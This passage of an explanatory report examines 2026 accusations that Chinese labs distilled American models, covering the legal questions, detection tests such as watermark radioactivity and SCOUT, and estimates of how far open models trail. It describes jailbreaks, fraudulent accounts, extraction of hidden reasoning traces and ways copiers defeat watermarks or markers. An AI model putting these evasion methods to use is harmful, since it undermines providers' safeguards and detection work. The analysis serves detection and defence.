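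"May partly explain" is a much weaker claim than "core", and the size of a collection doesn't show how much a model depends on it. Billions of tokens are a small addition to the trillions used in pretraining, but they could be most of the data used in fine-tuning. The agencies' claim may therefore be true only of how some of these models learned to reason or use tools. Testing it would require evidence about the accused companies' training data, or tests of the finished models.

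Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs of distillation that the agencies tell providers to look for, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limit. Either can have an innocent cause, such as an automated business process, so these signs are a better reason to investigate a customer than to accuse one.

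### The replies and the missing records

The accused companies have said little in public. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought at the time that nobody could yet say whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. Moonshot declined to comment after the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

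China's government has replied more forcefully. Its embassy called a White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, the Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commercial activity, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

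This defends distillation as a technique, which the American agencies and companies also accept as legitimate. It doesn't address the allegations about stolen API keys, false identities or customers' requests sent to Claude.

The Chinese side has a stronger point about evidence. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, says the agencies provided none. The agencies did name models and methods, but outsiders can't check the claims from a list of names. IBTimes UK similarly points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the claims about GPT-6 Astra.

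In February, Anthropic said it had linked accounts to the laboratories through internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could see it. Other details are weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

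The September report gives more technical detail about other kinds of misuse than about distillation. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published web domains and a network address that other companies could look for, but it published no such list for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic has good reasons to keep full logs private, since they contain customers' data and copiers could learn from them how to avoid detection. But it could let an independent auditor inspect a sample and publish the conclusions.

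OpenAI's report about Moonshot adds some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar attempts to recover hidden reasoning. But the two reports aren't fully independent, since American AI companies share information about distillation with each other. Anthropic also has a political interest in the issue. It supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

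### What the law covers

The clearest legal claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers, with some exceptions, from using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic cited its terms of service and regional restrictions in February. Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of "corporate law", which is more than Anthropic claimed. IBTimes UK notes that the allegations mainly concern possible breaches of service agreements and that no court has established them.

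A proxy service that opens an account accepts the provider's terms, but a laboratory that buys transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to them. Anthropic would then need a legal claim other than breach of contract against the laboratory, and it might also struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. Using stolen payment cards or API keys can be a crime whether or not anyone trains a model on the results.

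Copyright in the outputs is an uncertain basis for a claim. US law requires a human author, and the Copyright Office says that a prompt alone doesn't normally make someone the author of what a model generates. An answer may have enough human contribution to qualify, for example when it reproduces a customer's own writing. But the rights would then usually belong to the customer, because Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of what Claude writes for them.

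US trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but it allows reverse engineering. Answers that anyone can buy are hard to describe as secret, even in large numbers. Hidden reasoning traces are easier to describe that way, because providers encrypt or summarise them. A company could also argue that fraudulent accounts are an improper way to obtain a secret, which the law prohibits. It would still have to show what was secret about the traces and that the accused company had acquired them.

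The US government has responded mostly with coordination and warnings. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused actors based mainly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, to extract capabilities from American models. According to ASIS International, the planned responses include sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

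Neither the memorandum nor the September advisory imposed a sanction. In September, China's commerce ministry still described American sanctions as threats and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. American businesses are also divided. The Straits Times reports that dozens of startups wrote to the Trump administration in July, urging it to be cautious about banning or strictly limiting foreign models.

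### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics say American companies are objecting to something they do themselves. China's commerce ministry claims that some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. The comparison is imperfect, because a company has the owner's permission when it distils an open-weight model whose licence allows it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does.

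According to Engadget, OpenAI pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted in court that his US company xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. The agencies' advisory lists xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied.

AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so it can seem unfair for them to object when someone trains on those models' output. Companies have replied to authors that training on published work is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. In June 2025, a federal judge accepted this argument for Anthropic's training on books but not for the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

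Anthropic replies that it objects to covert distillation campaigns, not to distillation itself. It points to fraudulent accounts and evaded restrictions, and argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Like the judge's distinction, this one depends on how someone obtained the material as well as what they used it for. The reply is convincing against a laboratory that used stolen keys, but less so against one that paid for ordinary access and broke only the rule against training a competitor, because many authors would have set the same rule for AI companies if anyone had asked them.

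## Testing whether one model was trained on another's outputs

A provider's account records can show that someone collected a model's outputs, but not that a particular student model learned from them. Investigators have to examine the student itself to find that out, but two models can resemble each other for many reasons. One developer may have distilled the other's model, trained on web pages that contain its writing, or bought data from the same vendor. The two models may also share a base model, or their developers may use similar training methods. On the GPT-6 Astra allegations, IBTimes UK notes that similar outputs alone don't establish that one company trained on another's.

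### How an alternative explanation weakens the evidence

Suppose a new chatbot sometimes says that it is Claude. Investigators think that 60% of models distilled from Claude would do this, but only 1% of models that had never seen Claude's writing. The ratio of these two figures, the likelihood ratio, is 60. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the odds that the investigators gave to distillation beforehand:

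$$\frac{P(\text{distilled}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{not distilled}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{distilled})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{not distilled})}\times\frac{P(\text{distilled})}{P(\text{not distilled})}$$

If they started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds are now 15 to 1, or 94%.

Then they learn that the developer trained the chatbot on a recent copy of the web, which contains many Claude conversations. If 30% of undistilled models trained on such data would also call themselves Claude, the likelihood ratio is only 2. The probability of distillation then rises only from 20% to 33%, even though the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed.

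A good test therefore looks for something that is common in distilled models and rare under every realistic alternative. The available tests also differ in the access they require and in what a copier can do to defeat them:

| Test | What the tester needs | What may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Chat access | Removing model names from the training data |
| Similar answers | Answers from both models | Rewriting the teacher's answers |
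| Sentence patterns | Answers from the suspect and several possible teachers | Rewriting, or further training on other text |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version of it | Unusual instructions to the teacher |
| Watermark | A secret key, plus the suspect's text or probabilities | Rewriting, or further training |
| Planted marker | A secret list of markers and chat access | Filtering out odd answers, or never asking about the marked topics |

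### Names and similar answers

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used an automated tool that keeps rewriting prompts until a model contradicts its own identity. DeepSeek-V3 falsely claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts, or 7% when prompts that mentioned such identities themselves were excluded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no suspicious replies. A language model judged the replies, and people who checked samples for four models confirmed 96% to 100% of the false claims it had flagged. The study gives no error rate for using these claims to detect distillation.

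Base models made far more false claims than the assistants built from them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 21% and 0.1%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as more distillation in base models. It seems more likely that a base model continues the kind of text it has seen, including web pages where chatbots introduce themselves, and that later training teaches the assistant its own name. Since the assistant's training includes all of the base model's, the drop also shows how easily a developer can remove this sign of distillation.

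The same study had a language model rate how similar other models' answers were to GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74. The ranking depends on the measure. When similarity was measured by shared word pairs, Microsoft's Phi-4 was closer to GPT-4o than the earlier version of GPT-4o was.

Shared mistakes are better evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs than shared correct answers are, because any two accurate models agree most of the time. If both models give the same wrong date for an obscure battle, the match is unlikely to be chance, but both may have learned the date from the same web page.

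### Sentence patterns

A student model also picks up its teacher's grammatical patterns. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace each word with a tag for its part of speech and count sequences of three to five tags. Their method, SCOUT, averages these counts over many answers from each candidate teacher. It drops the patterns that all the candidates use about equally, then measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's average.

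The closest candidate isn't always the best suspect, because some models write in a generic style that is close to everyone's. SCOUT corrects for this by using the other candidates' distances from the same model:

$$Z=\frac{\text{suspect's distance}-\text{other candidates' average distance}}{\text{spread of the other candidates' distances}}$$

Suppose the suspect is a distance of 0.30 from model A and 0.32 from model B. The other candidates average a distance of 0.31 from A, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.40 from B, with a spread of 0.04. Subtracting the average from the suspect's distance and dividing by the spread gives scores of −0.5 for A and −2 for B, so B is the more likely teacher even though the suspect is closer to A.

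Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that various groups had developed from two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. SCOUT correctly picked R1 from ten candidate teachers for all twelve, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. PoS Templates, an older method that classifies individual answers by their grammar, got nine right on mathematics and one on conversation. Because the twelve models descend from only two R1-trained models, this is weaker evidence than twelve independent successes would be.

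In a separate experiment, SCOUT also had the option of naming no teacher. It identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversations. When the team removed the real teacher from the list, SCOUT named no teacher for any student in either group. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly names a teacher 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 19 tries.

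SCOUT became much worse at identifying the exact teacher when the list included closely related models. Further fine-tuning could also hide an earlier teacher completely, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on another's outputs. SCOUT's tests have not yet included copiers who rewrite the teacher's answers to avoid detection.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

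Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use token probabilities instead of grammar. They measure how well the suspect predicts text from each possible teacher, and compare this with an earlier version of the suspect. With $\ell$ for the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, the score for a teacher's text $y$ is

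$$f(y)=\ell_{\text{earlier}}(y)-\ell_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

For example:

| Text from | $\ell$ for earlier version | $\ell$ for suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Teacher B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The suspect model predicts B's text better than A's, but so did its earlier version, probably because B writes predictable prose. A's text has become much more probable under the newer version, which suggests that the suspect was trained on A's outputs.

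Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students on outputs from three teachers, then tested whether their method could pick out each student's teacher from four candidates. It did so almost perfectly. Without the earlier version, the same probabilities identified the teacher for 29% of the students of a Llama teacher and for none of the others, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one series of tests, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on R1's outputs.

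It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. The test detected 13 of the 19 students with no false alarms when the team set its threshold using other students of the same teachers, but it gave false alarms in 5 of 19 cases when the teacher was new to it. The test also needs a version of the student from before the distillation. Jang and colleagues found that using an already distilled version reduced the test's successes on mathematical prompts from twelve of twelve to three.

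When the researchers hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Outsiders therefore can't rely on this test for models whose reasoning is hidden. A provider could still use it, since it has its own models' traces. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models whose history is disputed, in what they call a preliminary exploration. When they compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with a preview of QwQ released before DeepSeek-R1, R1 was the best match among the possible teachers. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top. This is relevant to OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek copied its models, but the possible teachers may have learned from each other, and the earlier version used for comparison was a much older DeepSeek model.

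Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, address the lack of a fair comparison by training their own comparison models. Some learn from the teacher's reasoning and others only from reference answers to the tasks. They then check which group the suspect resembles. The test identified every distilled suspect at a false-alarm level of 2%, but so far they have tried it with only one teacher and one type of student. It could also mistake a model that learned from the teacher's text on the web for one whose developer had queried the teacher.

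### Watermarks that survive training

The tests described so far look for accidental traces of the teacher model, but a provider can also watermark its outputs in advance. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text inherits a weak form of the watermark, which they call radioactivity.

In the scheme they mainly studied, the software combines the last two tokens with a secret key and uses the result to pick a random quarter of the vocabulary, the "green list". It adds 3 to the logit of every green token before choosing the next one. If green tokens had 25% of the probability before, they now have about 87%. The list changes with every pair of tokens, so readers don't notice a pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In unmarked text, the count $S$ among $N$ tokens follows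 a known distribution:

$$S\sim\text{Binomial}(N,\,0.25)$$

A student's preference for green tokens is much weaker, so the tester needs a lot of text. A result of 25.5% green tokens could easily happen by chance in a sample of 1,000, but in a sample of 225,000 it is 5.5 standard deviations above the expected count, which would happen by chance in only about one in 50 million tests (the p-value).

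Simply counting green tokens in the student's ordinary output works poorly. The student can only have learned the preference for token pairs that it saw in training, and the green list for one pair says nothing about the list for another. Sander and colleagues therefore concentrate on pairs that are likely to have been in the training data:

1. If the tester can see the student's probabilities, the tester feeds it watermarked text from the teacher and checks whether its predicted next tokens are green.
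2. If the tester can see only text, the tester sends prompts like those the copier probably used. Only tokens that follow pairs found in the teacher's watermarked outputs count.
3. In both cases, each combination of pair and next token counts once, and pairs that already appeared in the text given to the student don't count.

The third step prevents false alarms. A student can repeat green tokens from a watermarked prompt even if it was never trained on the teacher's outputs. In the text-only test, models that had not been trained on those outputs got average p-values below $10^{-30}$ when this step was skipped. The average was 0.42 when it was included, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

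For the experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and the team trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. "Known outputs" in this table means that the provider had kept the text it sent to the copier:

| What the tester sees | Known outputs? | Watermarked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Yes | 1% | below $10^{-30}$ |
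| Text only | Yes | 1% | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Probabilities | No | 5% | below $10^{-5}$ |
| Text only | No | at least 10% | below $10^{-5}$ |

The setting in the last row is closest to the reported campaigns, where thousands of accounts hide who collected what and the student may be available only through an API. Testing in that setting required about 1.5 million tokens of the student's output, or roughly 10,000 queries.

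How well the test works depends heavily on the watermark's design. When the green list depended on one previous token, the p-value in a text-only test was about $10^{-44}$. With four previous tokens, it was about 0.04, because the student saw each sequence too rarely to learn from it. In one test, further training on human-written text raised the p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which weakened the signal but didn't remove it. Sander and colleagues expect rewriting the watermarked text to weaken the signal too. Rawat and colleagues cite later work showing that further training can often weaken or remove such watermarks.

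A tiny p-value rules out chance, but there may still be an innocent explanation. If customers post watermarked answers online, a developer who scrapes the web can train on them without querying the teacher, and the new model can pick up the watermark. Sander and colleagues also mention that people hired to write training data sometimes use ChatGPT to do it.

Later work has tried to make the watermark easier to inherit. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs it using a stand-in student, because the provider doesn't know which model a copier will train. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) watermarks mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The team trained ordinary Llama students on 40,000 watermarked passages, and its detector flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. A single flagged text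 therefore gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 60. But all the training passages carried the watermark, which is unlikely in a real copying campaign.

### Planted markers

A planted marker is a behaviour that the provider hides in some answers. Suppose a provider has 20 secret questions, each with ten equally good answers. It picks one answer to each question at random and always gives that answer. An unrelated model would match the provider's answer on about two questions, and would match on ten or more about seven times in a million. Paraphrasing the training data wouldn't remove this marker, because the choice of answer stays the same.

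The main weakness of marking answers is that the copier has to collect the marked ones, and a copier who never asks about the marked subject may never receive the marker. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which describes a marker based on the structure of a sentence's meaning, includes an experiment designed around this problem. The copier always collects 1,000 answers, but the number of questions about mathematics, the marked subject, varies from none to 400.

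*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods for detecting distillation often rely on watermarks that the model's owner added in advance. Watermarks can't help detect training on outputs that a copier collected before the owner started watermarking.

### Claude's style in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the records behind their accusations against Moonshot. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in the models instead. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, they used some hidden reasoning they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to test open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

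In the main experiment, they took 30 difficult exam questions and started Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Claude's, often only a few words. Kimi K3 wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. The team then measured how many short word sequences the answer shared with the beginning of Claude's answer, using the closest match from batches of up to 100 attempts. As controls, they repeated the test with another open-weight model, Inkling, and had Kimi K3 and Inkling supply openings for each other. The table gives the overlap with the model that supplied the opening, first without the opening and then with it:

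| Model tested | Opening from | Science and maths questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

When given an opening in Claude's words, Kimi K3 produced answers more similar to Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions, and only its shifts towards Claude remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On one physics question, its answer began with the same heading as Claude's, "Setting Up the Problem", which it hadn't used without the opening. Without the opening, Kimi K3's answers were less similar to Claude's than Inkling's were, so an ordinary similarity test would have missed the effect.

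A second experiment used four-word openings on 90 mathematics and programming problems and measured how well a classifier could distinguish the style of each model's reasoning from Claude's. A score of 1 meant perfect separation, and 0.5 meant no better than guessing. Claude's opening lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi K3. An opening from the model's own earlier reasoning had almost no effect.

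These shifts are small, since the classifier could still separate the models almost perfectly. One control also weakens the result for Kimi K3. Opening its responses with four words from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered its score to 0.96, which brought it at least as close to Claude as opening with Claude's own words did. Part of the shift may therefore be a general effect of an unfamiliar opening.

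The models' most characteristic phrases changed more clearly. The team listed 40 for each model. GLM-5.2's list shared no phrases with Claude's without the opening and 15 with it, including variations on "hmm let me reconsider". Kimi K3's overlap with Claude's list rose from none to 12. When the opening came from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2's list shared about six phrases with Claude's, and Kimi K3's shared about nine.

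The team found no sign that the models had memorised Claude's reasoning. Kimi K3 would need around ten billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage of it. For a passage of the same length from Claude's visible answer, after the short opening, Kimi K3 would need about 400,000 attempts and Inkling more than $10^{14}$.

Panfilov and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and say it can't establish that distillation caused the resemblance. They had few traces, mostly from mathematics and programming benchmarks, and couldn't collect more because the providers had blocked the method they had used. The recovered traces may also differ from the real ones. In addition, the team accessed the open-weight models through outside services whose settings it didn't control.

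The visible answers are the strongest part of the evidence, because the controls make it less likely that Kimi K3 tends to copy any opening. These answers suggest that Kimi K3 learned from text in Claude's style, which could have come from Anthropic's API, a data vendor or conversations that users posted online. Anthropic could run a larger test to measure whether Claude's reasoning became unusually probable from one version to the next, since it has all of Claude's real traces, and Kimi K3 and its predecessors are open-weight models.

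## How close copies come to the original's abilities

Signs of Claude's style in Kimi K3 don't show how much of Claude's ability Kimi K3 acquired. A student model can learn phrases from little data, but its performance on hard tasks depends on much more.

### What limits a student

A copy's size is one limit on how close it comes to the original's abilities. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, R1 scored 71.5%, the copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the copy with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The smallest copy came much closer to R1 on the MATH benchmark, so anyone who tested it only on mathematics would greatly overestimate its abilities. Epoch AI would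 be surprised if a copy a hundred times smaller than the original could keep the same broad range of abilities.

A copy's abilities also depend on its base model. The smallest student started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which probably explains part of its uneven results. As "The False Promise" argued, training on a limited set of answers can't make up for knowledge that the base model lacks.

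A student model also learns only from answers to the copier's prompts. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, says finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of distillation, especially prompts that come with an environment for later reinforcement learning (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

Stronger teacher models don't reliably produce better training data. According to Lambert, the leading open projects that publish reasoning data have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest models, and a smaller model is often the best teacher. He describes fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs as the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and applying reinforcement learning.

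### Distillation scaling laws

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of how a student model's performance depends on its teacher. The team, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities for each next token. The team measured each model's cross-entropy loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means better prediction.

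They found that this formula predicts a student's loss $L_S$ to within about 1%:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The teacher's size and training data don't appear, because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

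Everything after $L_T$ is the student's shortfall, the amount by which it fails to match the teacher. More parameters or more tokens reduce it. A better teacher increases it, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Some invented numbers show what can happen:

| Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| 2.40 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 2.20 | 0.45 | 2.65 |

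The third teacher is the best model but produces a worse student than the second, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which depends on how well each trains as well as its size. A teacher can therefore be too strong for a student even if it isn't much larger.

The study also compared distillation with ordinary training on the same budget. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student up to a certain amount of computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training does at least as well. If the developer must first train a teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is better even below the threshold. A copier has the advantage of a teacher that someone else has already paid to train.

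The fitted constants and the thresholds depend on access to the teacher's token probabilities, so they can't be used to predict what a copier will get from an API that returns only text. The students also learned to predict web pages, not to reason or use tools. The finding that ordinary training eventually catches up depends on having plenty of ordinary data, and people have written far fewer records of long computer tasks than web pages.

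The capacity gap probably applies to text in some form. Small students struggle to learn from strong teachers' long reasoning traces, and Lambert's observation about the best teachers also suggests a gap. The formula can't predict where that gap begins for a student trained on Claude's answers.

### When a student beats its teacher

A copier can filter a teacher's outputs and train the student only on the good ones. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set on 40% of its attempts. With five attempts per problem, it will solve about 92% of the problems at least once ($1-0.6^5$). If a program can check the solutions, the copier can discard the failures and train the student on the rest. A student that learned to produce those solutions on its first attempt would beat its teacher's 40%. Filtering can't help with problems the teacher never solves.

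In Kim and Rush's translation experiment, a student model trained on its teacher's beam-search translations beat the teacher by 1.2 BLEU when both models chose the most probable word at each step. The student did not beat the teacher when both used beam search.

A student can also learn from several teachers, such as one that is better at programming and another that is better at mathematics. If it is then trained with reinforcement learning, it can find solutions that none of its teachers produced. In *OS-Wizard*, the larger student learned from more than one teacher and beat the strongest of them by over 21 percentage points on scientific software tasks.

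Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers, in experiments that included teachers smaller than the student. Their formula can't describe these cases because it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher. A student can therefore do better than its teacher on one kind of task, though it may still be far behind on others.

### How far open-weight models trail

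Epoch AI is one of several groups that have estimated how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. It uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

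In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

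Later estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 estimate of about 7 months' lag on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and an October estimate of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The tests differ from the earlier ones, so these estimates don't show that the gap has widened.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, which Lambert wrote days after that model's release in July, put the overall gap at perhaps three to five months. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate covered a narrower set of skills, so Kimi K3's strong results on general benchmarks don't refute it.

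### Why the lag doesn't measure distillation

These estimates compare the best models in two groups rather than a student with its teacher. They depend on computing power, research, data from other sources and release dates as well as distillation. If a company finishes a model but keeps it private for safety reasons, open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, with a score of 51 on another combined index. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Similarly, the models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests came out before April, when two closed models showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability the institute had seen. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged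 GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

The history of the gap between the best American and Chinese models doesn't show whether distillation narrowed it, either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, uses Epoch's chart to put the gap at about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 it was back to about 9. SCSP supports action against distillation but warns that the narrowing doesn't establish what caused it. The largest distillation campaigns that Anthropic has reported came later, in 2026, but nobody has published comparable counts for the earlier period.

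### Why benchmarks may flatter a copy

Copiers choose which skills to copy, and public benchmarks are an obvious guide. A model trained on thousands of the original's answers to benchmark-like questions may do well on the benchmark and much worse on a customer's unusual problem. Developers who don't copy can also train towards a benchmark, so this weakness doesn't prove that a model was distilled from another.

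Private tests reduce the problem. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measured how many months after closed models open models first passed the same scores on 17 benchmarks. The gap was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

Training towards public tests is a plausible explanation for the difference, but there are others. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting services, which may make the models perform worse. Some of the "private" benchmarks were also partly exposed to companies with closed models, which would exaggerate the gap. All the tests that the post classes as reasoning are private, so the public and private benchmarks differ in content as well as secrecy.

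Another test is whether a model is useful at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, even though the benchmark gap was at its smallest when it came out. That is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet reached users, so the model could hardly have memorised the answers.

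### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The American agencies make the strongest claim in this dispute, that distillation is "the critical core" of several Chinese companies' model development. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, also call for sanctions but describe the amount of ability transferred as "unclear and disputed" and credit Chinese companies with real advances. They worry that distillation makes China's independent abilities look greater than they are, much as Americans once overestimated the Soviet Union's missile production. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain.

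In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Lambert says he thinks distillation helps but isn't decisive. He points out that reinforcement learning requires a model to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computation in that stage, and another model's outputs can't replace them. He also notes that training on a teacher model's data can unexpectedly make the student model worse.

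After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert concluded that distillation had contributed relatively little to it, if anything. Interconnects quotes Moonshot's claim that changes to the model's architecture, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese labs are only distilling American models.

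A model's quality can't show how little its developer copied. Moonshot reported its efficiency figure itself, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Some of these came too late to be used for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, but others may have come early enough.

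The reported volumes are a better test of both positions. In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies that range to Anthropic's counts, with a lower figure of 1,000 for comparison:

| Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
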